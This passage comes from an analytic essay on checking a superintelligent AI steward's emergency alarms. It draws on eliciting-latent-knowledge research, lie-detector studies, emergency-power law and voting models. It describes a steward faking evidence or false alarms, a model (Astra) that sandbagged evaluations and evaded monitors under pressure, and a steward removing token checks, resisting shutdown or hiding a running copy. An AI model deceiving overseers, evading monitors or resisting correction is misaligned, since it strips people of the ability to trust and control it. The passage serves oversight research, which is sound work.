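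The National Institute for Public Policy views Team B more favorably, crediting it with exposing real weaknesses in how the CIA worked. The Senate committee agreed that some of the criticism was valid and found that the two technical groups had made a constructive contribution, with give-and-take on both sides. Data can often settle a question about a weapon, but the same data fit very different theories of what Soviet leaders wanted.

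An agency that raises too many false alarms can also cancel the benefit of a second source. Suppose it still detects 80% of crises but raises false alarms in half of all quiet periods. The steward could win up to 48 votes by raising false alarms in 69% of quiet periods, because the agency would agree with half of them. Voters would again make 30 mistakes (24 needless renewals and 6 missed crises), even though the agency is completely independent of the steward.

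Fear of missing a catastrophe could easily push an agency in this direction. Its staff would be disgraced for missing a real virus but seldom for raising a false alarm. One remedy is to choose staff with a range of views, as the Senate committee recommended. Another is to include some who believe the steward has too much power, provided they can't suppress evidence of a real danger.

### Is a human agency too weak to help?

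A superintelligent steward may detect dangers that no human agency could find, so an 80% detection rate looks optimistic. A weaker agency would still help, though not much. If it detected only 30% of crises and still raised false alarms in 10% of quiet periods, the steward could win at most 53 votes instead of 60, and voters would make 23 mistakes instead of 30. If the agency detected only 10% of crises, it would be as likely to raise the alarm in a quiet period as in a crisis, so its reports would be useless.

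Even many people working together may not be able to make up the difference. Rost discusses Hélène Landemore's argument that groups who think in diverse ways can outperform individual experts, however capable. But he points out that the argument assumes everyone involved has a broadly similar kind of mind, and may not apply to an AI whose abilities differ in kind.

A better answer is that the steward can tell the agency which laboratory and freezer to search, and the agency can take its own sample. An agency that would have found only 30% of viruses by itself might confirm nearly all of them with directions this precise. An honest steward would have good reason to give those directions, even if it had to keep the genome secret from the public.

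A dishonest steward could put a virus in the freezer before giving the directions, so the agency should also look for evidence the steward hadn't mentioned, such as orders for equipment, traces of the virus elsewhere in the building and people who remember the work. A superintelligence could fake all of that, but each extra piece would give it another chance to make a mistake or leave a witness.

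The steward could also try to cause false alarms at the agency. If it scattered harmless fragments of a virus near the agency's samplers, the agency might report an outbreak in good faith, and voters would treat this as confirmation. The agency's 10% false-alarm rate would come from periods when nobody was trying to trick it. Realistic tests would include outsiders who secretly tried to fool the agency, though human testers would probably miss some tricks that a superintelligence could invent.

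People may be unable to check some dangers even if the steward tells them where to look. The steward might predict that two harmless technologies will become catastrophic in combination eight years from now, for reasons no person can follow. People would have nothing physical to inspect, and if the steward were wrong, a rival AI might make the same mistake. Voters would then have little else to rely on besides what they could learn about the steward's honesty.

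## Whether the steward's honesty can be trained or inspected

When people can't check a danger, they might still be able to check the steward. AI researchers call a system *aligned* if it has the aims its builders intended. An aligned steward would presumably raise the alarm only when it believed there was a crisis, publish the median projected death toll along with the worst one, and tell voters if national agencies could do its job just as well.

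According to the argument from alignment, making the steward honest would solve the whole problem. A steward that wants what voters want has no use for false alarms, well-timed warnings or misleading comparisons, so its monopoly does no harm and its superior knowledge protects them. In the running example, voters who believed an honest steward would make no mistakes in 100 votes, compared with 13 if they relied on the human agency that detects 80% of crises. Someone persuaded by this argument would fund work on making the steward honest before funding rival laboratories.

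### Would voters know?

An honest steward can still lose the vote in a real crisis if voters doubt its honesty, because a dishonest one could give the same warning. Supporters of the argument can answer that voters in the running example need to be only 57% sure the steward is honest, and that a society that gave a machine this much authority was probably surer than that.

But the 57% depends on how common crises are. If voters think there is only a 5% chance of a crisis before they hear the alarm, they must be about 95% sure the steward is honest for the alarm to raise that chance to 50%. Supporters might add that an honest steward would help people inspect it. A dishonest one might volunteer too, so how much this helps depends on how well the inspection can detect dishonesty.

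### Sincere overstatement

A steward may mean well and still overstate dangers because it considers a missed disaster much worse than a false alarm. If it thinks a missed disaster is nine times as bad, it will want people to act whenever the chance of a crisis is at least 10%. Voters who hear only that there is an emergency can't tell whether the steward puts the chance at 10% or 90%.

Voters could ask the steward for the probability that the crisis is real. If an honest steward answered 10% and the voters' threshold was 50%, they would let the mandate lapse. This works if the steward's caution affects only its advice, but caution can also bias its estimates. Suppose its trainers penalized it nine times as heavily for each death it failed to predict as for each predicted death that didn't happen. It would minimize the penalty by giving a toll that was too high nine times out of ten. If half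 of all possible outbreaks would kill fewer than 50,000 people and one in ten would kill more than 3 million, the steward would learn to answer "3 million" without meaning to deceive anyone.

Supporters of the argument would rightly call this bad training. Trainers could use scoring rules that give a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability it believes. People could also check whether events that the steward calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. But both remedies need many questions with known answers, and catastrophes are rare. The builders of a guardian might also want it to be extremely cautious, in which case the overstatement would result from the aims they intended it to have.

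### Dependence on goodwill

A different objection applies even if everyone knows the steward is honest and accurate. As Rost recounts, the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, whether or not it ever does. A servant with a kind master is still not free, because the servant's comfort depends on the master staying kind. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent steward wrongs people unless they can effectively contest what it does.

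Supporters can reply that people do have such a means, because they can vote the steward out. They could also appeal to fiduciary theory, which treats a government as something like a trustee. In Evan Fox-Decent's version, people don't have to choose their trustee or know as much as it does, but it must act in their interest and they must be able to revoke the arrangement. Supporters could add that a virus that killed 300 million people would take away far more freedom than five years of honest guardianship.

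Rost considers fiduciary theory the most hospitable to an AI authority, but he notes that it relies on people's ability to oversee the authority and revoke its power. Under an epistemic monopoly, voters keep the legal power to revoke, but the steward controls what they know when they use it. To contest a decision, they would also have to recognize that it was arbitrary, and they couldn't do that if the steward sealed a laboratory and said the virus had been there.

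Pettit's objection gives people a reason to limit the mandate even under the best possible steward. It doesn't show that they should always refuse a mandate, since someone might reasonably accept domination to prevent 300 million deaths but not to prevent a bad flu season. Inspecting the steward can't settle which crises justify accepting domination, but it might show whether the steward is honest.

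### The guarded vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published the best-known version of the problem of inspecting an AI's knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owner to operate. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted video the owner would like.

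A video of a fake diamond, or one from a camera that somebody has tampered with, looks as good to the owner as a video of a safe diamond. To predict the video correctly, the AI must somehow have taken the tampering into account. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting the AI to report such facts when asked.

Christiano and his coauthors think independent cameras are worth having but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough AI might fool every camera, and the owner would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. They would rather train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

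The natural way to train the steward to be honest is to use simple cases where people know the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. But there are two ways to do well in training. A *direct translator* works out what is happening in the vault and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that. When people judge every training case correctly, both give the same answers, so training can't distinguish them. When people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistakes.

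The vault example involves false signs of safety, but the same problem arises with false signs of danger. Suppose the steward's files show an engineered virus in a certain freezer, and inspectors ask the steward whether the virus is there. A direct translator will say yes if it is there and no if it isn't, while a human simulator will say yes in both cases, because a person who read the files would believe them. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes an equivalent pair of worlds in which the camera shows the same thing but only one still contains the diamond. Voters who thought there was a 50% chance that the virus was there before the inspectors asked should still think so afterward if they know that a human simulator answered.

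This could happen without any plan to deceive. Trainers might hide harmless samples in 1,000 freezers, leave another 1,000 empty, and reward the steward for correctly saying which are which. A human simulator could get all 2,000 right, because in each case the trainers knew the truth.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is what the system believes most likely. They consider training that rewards a system only for how it behaves and doesn't otherwise favor one capable system over another. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training, such training may produce a system that says what the evaluator would believe, even if the feedback is always correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the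 system can learn to predict, every fully capable system the training produces will be dishonest.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but trainers might still get an honest steward by luck, or because honesty is simpler to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to improve the odds by training a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that it can later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The model would have to extend the pattern correctly beyond any evaluator it had met, and outsiders would still want a way to check that it had done so.

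Another difficulty is translation. ARC describes the core problem as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. If the AI guarding the diamond records only what is at each point in space, it is easy to work out from that record whether the diamond is in the vault. "Is there a virus in the freezer?" is probably just as easy to translate. A danger that the steward understands through concepts no human has would be much harder to translate.

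### Finding out what a model hides

Researchers can partly test this by training language models to keep secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, another to follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and a third to assume the user was a particular sex while denying that it knew. Another AI then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret, using various methods to draw it out.

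Many of the methods improved the auditor's guesses. Those that used only the model's text helped most, and those that examined its internal activity helped less. This is good news for inspectors who can question a steward but can't look inside it. However, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was the user's sex, it had only two options. Inspectors asking whether a virus exists would also be choosing between two answers, but they might never think to ask whether the steward had watched the virus's makers for six months.

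A model that denies something may also have learned to produce the denial by reflex, without believing the opposite, in which case it isn't lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that one of the earlier models, trained to treat users as female, still assumed they were male 23% of the time on new questions. Cooney and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models of their own and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed the opposite of what it told the user. One model privately reasoned that the user was female, used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, and then denied knowing the user's sex.

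They tried four lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. Three of them don't read the model's reasoning. The table shows their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies they caught and the share of honest answers they correctly labeled honest. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | What it examines | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
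| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | Replies to 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects | 85% | 50% |

The detectors could still tell lies from honest answers better than these scores suggest. For example, the Apollo probe rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer 75% of the time, down from 91%, but its cutoff for calling something a lie no longer worked well. In tests of 31 models told to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Nobody knows whether this trend holds for models that have learned to lie in training.

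The fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning along with its answer, scored 82% on the models trained to lie, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Such selection is hard to avoid, because researchers need some way to find out what a test model believes before they can tell whether it is lying. The test therefore covers only lies that people can already detect somehow, and a steward's lies might not be among them.

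*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lie detector can respond to something other than dishonesty. The tests used a public collection of lies and honest answers from four models, including lies about knowledge, in which a model says "I do not know the answer" to a question it can answer. One type of detector compares a model's internal activity with its activity when it plays honest and deceptive characters. This detector transferred well between different kinds of lie on three of the four models. But on lies about knowledge, it mostly reacted to the wording of a denial, whether or not the denial was true.

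To get around this, the researchers compared 60 questions the models could answer with 60 that nobody could, and put the same denial after each. The difference in internal activity helped separate lies from identically worded honest answers on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. When the researchers set the cutoffs to flag only 1% of honest answers as lies, none of the six detectors tested this way caught half of the lies on any model.

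### What a weak detector is worth

Even a poor lie detector could help in a renewal vote. Suppose it catches 65% of the steward's false alarms and clears 65% of its honest ones. A steward that announces every crisis, and wants to win even when the detector flags its alarm, can now raise false alarms in at most 23% of quiet periods:

(30 ÷ 70) × (35 ÷ 65) = 23%

Without the detector it could do so in 43%. Over 100 votes, the detector would reduce the steward's renewals from 60 to 46 and voters' mistakes from 30 to 16. Cooney and colleagues call using detectors as one source of evidence among several the "weak hope", and they consider it plausible.

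Cooney and colleagues' strong hope is that a detector could support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. To raise voters' confidence that an alarm is honest from 50% to 95%, a clean result would have to be 19 times as likely for an honest alarm as for a false one. A detector that caught 95% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of honest statements would be good enough. They conclude that current methods are nowhere near this.

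The tests were also easier than inspecting a steward would be, because nobody had trained the models to beat the detectors. A capable model might recognize a test and make its lies easier to spot there than in real use. Inspectors would also have to be sure that the machine they were examining was the one that had raised the alarm, because a steward that maintained its own computers could present an honest copy.

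### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Current AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. The best-performing detector in Cooney and colleagues' tests used this written reasoning. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* disclosed that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less *monitorable* in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The model's system card called the decrease "substantial," according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

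*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes OpenAI's tests of Astra with and without pressure to evade monitoring. Under pressure, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI cautions that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model can therefore become better behaved and harder to check at the same time, which is awkward for voters because they benefit from the better behavior only if they can find out about it.

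OpenAI says the results show the importance of auditing models in ways that go beyond reading their written reasoning. Design choices may make this more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that several safety experts worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same internal layers repeatedly and can do more of their thinking without writing it down. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. People could make readable reasoning a condition of a steward's mandate, but they might have to accept a less capable steward, and the reasoning might still be dishonest.

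### Checking forecasts against each other

People can find some errors in a forecast without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the system that made it contradicts itself. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested AI systems this way in 2023. A chess program stronger than any human valued equivalent positions differently. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get worse and then better again, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to his criminal history.

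Paleka and other colleagues extended the idea to forecasting in 2024, measuring inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell the forecaster a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, so consistency can hint at accuracy before the results are known.

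Inspectors could use such checks on the steward. Suppose it tells voters that the chance of an outbreak is 20% if they let the mandate lapse and 2% if they renew it, and it thinks they are equally likely to do either. It should then put the overall chance of an outbreak at 11%. If it has told hospitals to prepare for a 3% chance, at least one of these figures is wrong. As in a debate between AIs, people could spot the contradiction without understanding how the steward made its forecasts.

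This would catch careless exaggeration and perhaps some sincere bias, but not a steward that answered every question as if an invented virus were real. A superintelligence could presumably make those answers as consistent as an honest steward's answers about a real virus.

### If an inspection succeeded

Suppose inspectors one day have a perfect way to find out what the steward believes, and it believes the virus exists and will kill 300 million people. Voters could then rule out deliberate fabrication or exaggeration. The inspectors could also find out when the steward first knew of the virus, whether it could have stopped the work sooner, and whether it left out any figures because they would lose it votes. Outside laboratories couldn't answer any of these questions by testing a sample from the freezer, so inspection would be valuable even if the laboratories were excellent.

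The steward's sincere belief might still be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that a system's honest answers are always true if it is capable enough and in a position to work out the truth, but a contaminated sample might prevent even a superintelligence from working it out. Suppose the steward detects every crisis and sincerely raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet periods. With a prior of 30%, voters who knew that the steward was sincere should put the chance of a real crisis at 81% after an alarm. With a prior of 5%, they should put it at only 34%, so even a perfect inspection of the steward's honesty wouldn't be enough to win renewal at a threshold of 50%.

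Inspectors could ask the steward whether it believes the national agencies would fail. Its answer would be sincere but still a forecast of something nobody had tried. The belief also wouldn't show that renewal was the right response, which voters have to judge separately.

ARC limits its goal to straightforward questions, which have an unambiguous answer that the model knows. How much risk people should accept to govern themselves isn't such a question. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows more therefore has the right to rule. Even if a steward were right about the virus, the death toll and the weakness of the agencies, and voters believed all of it, they could still decide to put the agencies in charge.

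## Voting rules that do not depend on knowing whether the crisis is real

If no second source survives and nobody can inspect the steward, voters can't find out whether the virus exists. But whoever writes the mandate can still decide in advance how much harm a wrong vote does and how much the steward gains from an alarm. People drafting constitutions have tried several ways of doing this, because legislatures often have to vote on emergencies they can't check.

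### Separating the declaration from the power

In the Roman Republic, the Senate could call for a dictator when it saw a grave danger, and one of the two consuls, the chief executives, then appointed him. A consul couldn't appoint himself, and because the dictator would outrank him, the consul had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. In a 2004 survey of emergency powers, the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino treated this separation between declaring an emergency and holding the power as a central feature of the Roman model.

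Modern governments often let the same official declare an emergency and hold the powers that follow. The Mises Institute, which wants tighter limits on emergency powers, points out that US governors did both during covid.

If the steward's alarm is the only evidence of a crisis, the steward in effect declares the emergency as well as holding the power, even though humans vote on whether to renew that power. Roman senators, by contrast, could hear about an approaching army from people who had fled it.

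Suppose the mandate can continue only if an elected council declares an emergency, and the council's members lose most of their own powers when they do. The members would know no more than anyone else about whether the crisis was real, but they would be harder to persuade. They might refuse to declare an emergency unless they thought the chance of a crisis was at least 75%. By the earlier formula (prior ÷ threshold), the steward could then win at most 40 votes in 100 instead of 60, and could raise false alarms in only 14% of quiet periods instead of 43%.

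An honest steward would also find the council harder to persuade in a genuine crisis. If members feared that the steward might be the kind that raises an alarm before every vote, they would need to be 86% sure of its honesty before acting, compared with 57% for ordinary voters.

### Rising majorities

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator." He explained in The American Prospect that a president acting alone could declare an emergency for only a week or two. A majority of both houses of Congress could then continue it for two months. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. He said he was not committed to the exact numbers.

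South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts up to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A simple majority can extend it for up to three months, and each later extension needs 60%.

Raising the required majority matters when voters differ in their beliefs or renewal thresholds. If they shared both, they would all vote the same way and the change would have no effect. Suppose an alarm leads all voters to the same estimate of the chance that the crisis is real, but their thresholds are spread evenly from 20% to 80%. If that estimate is 50%, half of them vote to renew, and a larger majority would require a more convincing alarm.

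| Majority required | Chance of a crisis that wins it | Most votes the steward can win | How sure voters must be that an honest steward is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60 in 100 | 57% |
| 60% | 56% | 54 in 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 62% | 48 in 100 | 74% |
| 80% | 68% | 44 in 100 | 80% |

Under this rule, a steward using the best policy at every step would win four renewals in a row about 7% of the time, compared with 13% if each renewal required only a simple majority. The improvement is fairly modest for such a demanding rule.

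The obvious objection is that a minority can end a mandate that people need. When renewal requires 80% of the vote, 21% of voters can block it, and some of them might oppose the steward whatever it said or hold out for favors. Ackerman answers that the escalator would still allow an emergency to continue if terrorists kept striking with devastating effect, because nearly everyone would then agree to extend it. That works for attacks people can see. But if a steward stopped every virus before anyone fell ill, it would probably lose the vote because its success had left voters with no visible sign of a crisis.

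The escalator could also tempt the steward to let a danger grow until the public could see it. Ackerman had a related worry that a government needing more and more votes would hide embarrassing facts. He therefore wanted opposition parties to hold most seats on the oversight committees and to have immediate access to all documents. Under an epistemic monopoly, the committees would have to rely on the steward's documents and could not independently check whether the crisis was real.

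Poland uses a fixed limit instead. Its president can declare a state of emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, for up to 60 more. No minority can hold out for favors over a second extension, because the law doesn't allow one. But if the danger outlasts the limit, officials must either give up their emergency powers or break the law.

A strict rule can also lead officials to use a different law. When covid arrived in 2020, South Africa's government declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute instead of using section 37. The statute let a minister extend the declaration a month at a time without a special majority, and the government kept it in force for about two years. A steward's mandate would have to prevent this, for instance by barring any other body from giving the steward the same powers under a different name.

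### Lapsing to a defensive core

When voters consider a lapse during a real crisis nine times as bad as a needless renewal (L = 9C), their threshold, C ÷ (C + L), is only 10%, so they renew with or without an alarm. But much of the harm from a lapse comes from having nothing to replace the steward. Suppose that when the mandate lapsed, its authority shrank to a small *defensive core* under human control. Health agencies would keep the air samplers, a reserve of vaccine factories and the power to quarantine a city. Control over all other laboratories and over borders would end. If this core prevented eight-ninths of the harm, L would fall to C:

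C ÷ (C + C) = 50%

An alarm would now have to raise the voters' estimate from 30% to 50%, so the vote could go either way. The core's more important benefit doesn't depend on alarms or on voters learning anything about viruses. If each needless renewal counts as one unit of harm, these voters do 70 units of harm over 100 votes without the core, because they renew every time. With it, they could ignore the steward and let every mandate lapse, which would do 30 units of harm in the 30 real crises.

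The core has to prevent about three-quarters of the harm, though, before the threshold passes the 30% prior and voters stop renewing. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be 18% and they would keep renewing.

The core also has to be small, because it limits people's freedom even in quiet periods, and a core as powerful as the original mandate would leave voters nothing to take back. If the core did a fifth as much harm in quiet periods as a needless renewal does, the total over 100 votes would be 44 units instead of 30.

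In a real crisis, people die even with a good core. A virus that would kill 300 million people without the core would still kill about 33 million with it. The core might do nothing to stop a danger that its designers didn't anticipate.

Similarly, when the US Congress fails to pass a budget, agencies can continue work that protects life and property, including air traffic control. During the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, air traffic controllers had to work without pay. On the last day, too few turned up at some centers, and flights around New York were delayed for hours. A core needs its own money and staff, or it will break down when people most need it. Like the handover plan, it needs human designers.

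### Taking away the gain from an alarm

In 1952 US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies," a line that *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies to President Trump. If emergency powers went to someone other than the steward, the steward would have less reason to exaggerate. For example, an alarm could transfer authority over laboratories and borders to a human health council for six months, while the date and terms of the steward's renewal vote stayed the same. The steward could advise the council but would not command anyone.

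The Crawford and Sobel model gives an idea of what voters would gain. In their simplest case, where severity runs from 0 to 1, the number of ranges a steward can credibly report is the largest whole number N for which:

2 × N × (N − 1) × bias < 1

With a bias of 0.25, N is 1, so voters respond to every danger as if its severity were 0.5. If the new rule cut the bias to 0.05, N would be 3, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The two viruses from the earlier example, one that would kill 30,000 people (severity 0.35) and one that would kill 300 million (0.95), would then fall into different ranges. Voters would respond as if the severity were 0.30 for the first and 0.73 for the second, which is still an underreaction to the deadlier virus.

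We don't know how much such a rule would reduce a steward's bias, but medicine offers a rough comparison. In 2000 South Korea stopped most doctors from selling the drugs they prescribed. Sylvia Park and colleagues reported in 2005 that doctors had prescribed antibiotics, which don't work on viruses, in 81% of viral cases before the change and 73% after it. For bacterial infections, the rate fell only from 92% to 90%. Taking away the profit reduced unnecessary treatment more than useful treatment, but most of the unnecessary treatment continued, perhaps because of habit or because patients expected it.

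A steward could have other reasons to exaggerate. If it thought the council was too timid, it might overstate a danger to make the council act. It might also hope that the council would fail and people would beg it to take over.

Punishing the steward for raising an alarm would overcorrect. If every alarm ended its term, a steward that wanted to stay in office would hide real dangers, and voters could no longer trust its reassurances. In the model, a bias toward understating danger destroys as much information as an equal bias toward exaggerating it.

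In a real crisis, the transfer puts somebody less capable in charge. If the steward would stop 95% of real viruses and the council only 60%, the transfer would let through an extra 35 in every 100. People might accept this for dangers that a well-advised council could handle, but not for dangers that require the steward to act within minutes.

### How often people renew emergency powers

Anyone designing a renewal rule should expect people to renew. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends each declared emergency after a year unless the president renews it, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. Good Morning America's *Here's a list of the 31 national emergencies* counted 58 declarations since 1976, of which 31 were still in effect through annual renewals.

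The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, updated in June 2026, lists 33 emergencies that presidents declared from November 1979 to September 14, 2001. Nine are still in effect, including one over Iran that began in 1979. Presidents formally ended another 22, in several cases by folding them into new emergencies. One, from 1980, seems never to have been renewed or formally ended.

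Only one of the 33 emergencies ended because its one-year term ran out. It protected Russian assets connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons and expired in 2013, but President Obama had declared a new emergency with the same practical effect a year earlier. Another technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and then continued.

One of the nine surviving emergencies concerns a danger much like the steward's virus. President George H. W. Bush declared an emergency over chemical and biological weapons in 1990. A broader one, covering all weapons of mass destruction, replaced it in 1994, and President Trump renewed that one in November 2025.

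The president both declares and renews these emergencies, so the record contains little evidence about votes by anyone else. Congress was supposed to be able to step in, but a 1983 Supreme Court case broke that check, according to Dayton's *Testimony* (2023). Congress now needs majorities large enough to override a veto to end an emergency (Federation of American Scientists, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*). The bill would have ended every new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most of them, though there might be fewer or shorter ones (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

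France provides a test with real votes. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency, which could continue beyond 12 days only if parliament agreed. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. Parliament passed all six extensions the government asked for, and the emergency lasted almost two years.

On July 14, 2016, President Hollande announced that he would let the state of emergency expire later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within days parliament extended the emergency for six months. By the time it ended in November 2017, a new statute had moved several of its powers, including a form of house search, into ordinary law.

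The French case suggests that regular votes alone won't end a mandate while people are frightened. It also shows that an emergency can formally end while many of its powers continue. This doesn't mean the French votes were mistaken, since the attacks were real and legislators couldn't know what would have happened without the emergency.

Requiring frequent approval has a drawback even when nobody is exaggerating. In Kentucky, a governor's emergency powers after a disaster now last 30 days unless the legislature extends them. After a bad tornado, part-time legislators would have to return to the capital to keep the response going.

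### The Gardener Federation

The Gardener Federation, Lucas Assis's 2026 scheme for 72 hours of emergency rule, combines several of these ideas. A randomly chosen person receives command through a *token*, a cryptographic key that expires when the 72 hours end. Assis wants the scheme to work even if that person lacks virtue.

Choosing the token holder at random removes most of the gain from raising an alarm. The list has between 7 and 20 candidates, so an AI on it that raised a false alarm would have at most a one-in-seven chance of receiving the token. Officials have approved the candidates through simulated crises, without knowing their identities. The holder can't rewrite the charter or leave orders in force afterward, and must face an inquiry within a day of stepping down.

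The two-thirds vote needed to activate the token is harder to win because members who vote yes give up their posts. If a member minds losing the post by an amount K, the threshold for voting yes becomes:

(C + K) ÷ (C + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, and losing the post feels a fifth as bad as either, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%. Members would have to take the vote seriously, but they would still rely on the steward's evidence. A member who gave up her career over the virus would prove only that she believed it was real. Some members who believed this might still vote no, hoping enough colleagues would give up their posts instead.

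The scheme would have trouble with a real virus. Finding the makers, testing a vaccine and distributing it would take much longer than 72 hours, and any quarantine the holder ordered would end with the token. A second activation would need another vote, and by then at least two-thirds of the members would have given up their posts. Another rule blocks any decision that the system can't work out how to reverse at a reasonable cost. Taken literally, it would forbid vaccinating a city or destroying the only stock of the virus.

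Assis acknowledges that the scheme can't be deployed today, partly because a limit on concentrated control restricts the companies and governments best able to build it. He leaves the activation thresholds for a future technical group to set, but no threshold would help much if the steward supplied the figures to compare with it.

### Can any rule bind the steward?

A steward might ignore the result of the vote. Human governments break their own emergency rules fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declared emergencies as unlawful, about 13%. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to more unlawful emergencies than natural disasters did. Among emergencies that responded to domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring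 one. This is only a correlation, but it is some reason to keep the list of grounds in a steward's mandate short.

About ninety dictators served in Rome over three centuries, and none overstayed the six-month limit. Then, in 82 BC, a special law made Sulla dictator for an indefinite period, as the German jurist Carl Schmitt recounts in a 1926 essay on the Endnotes website. Assis follows Machiavelli in thinking that the office's structure had kept it safe, not the virtue of Romans. The legal historian van den Berge, in *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, argues that the restraints on dictators were informal. If he is right, a scheme that copies the six-month limit into software leaves out much of what made dictators obey it.

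A human ruler who overstays needs soldiers to follow orders and clerks to process them, and some may refuse. A steward that runs its own machines needs far fewer people. Rost therefore argues that people must have a technically guaranteed way to shut down or correct such an AI, not just a legal right, and that this method must not require abilities the overseers lack. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build an AI that is capable enough to resist correction but reliably accepts it.

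Assis's token is meant as a technical guarantee, since his system cancels any command still unconfirmed when the 72 hours end. But it works only on machines that check for a valid token before obeying, and a steward that maintained the laboratory equipment could remove that check. People would need to build and service the locks themselves, and make each one shut unless they renewed it, so that they could end the mandate without having to fight the steward.

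The voting rules can help a great deal if the steward would obey a lost vote but will do almost anything to win one. If it is determined to stay and strong enough to succeed, both the rules and better information about the virus are useless. Many possible stewards fall between these extremes and might resist only if people seemed unable to manage without them. The defensive core also helps with these stewards, because a society that still runs its own laboratories can more credibly insist that the steward leave.

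People who know nothing about viruses can also check whether the steward follows a simple rule. They can see whether it handed over the laboratories on time, and agree beforehand to treat a missed deadline as a breach, whatever reason the steward gives. They would find it much harder to notice a copy of the steward still running on a machine it claimed to have given up.
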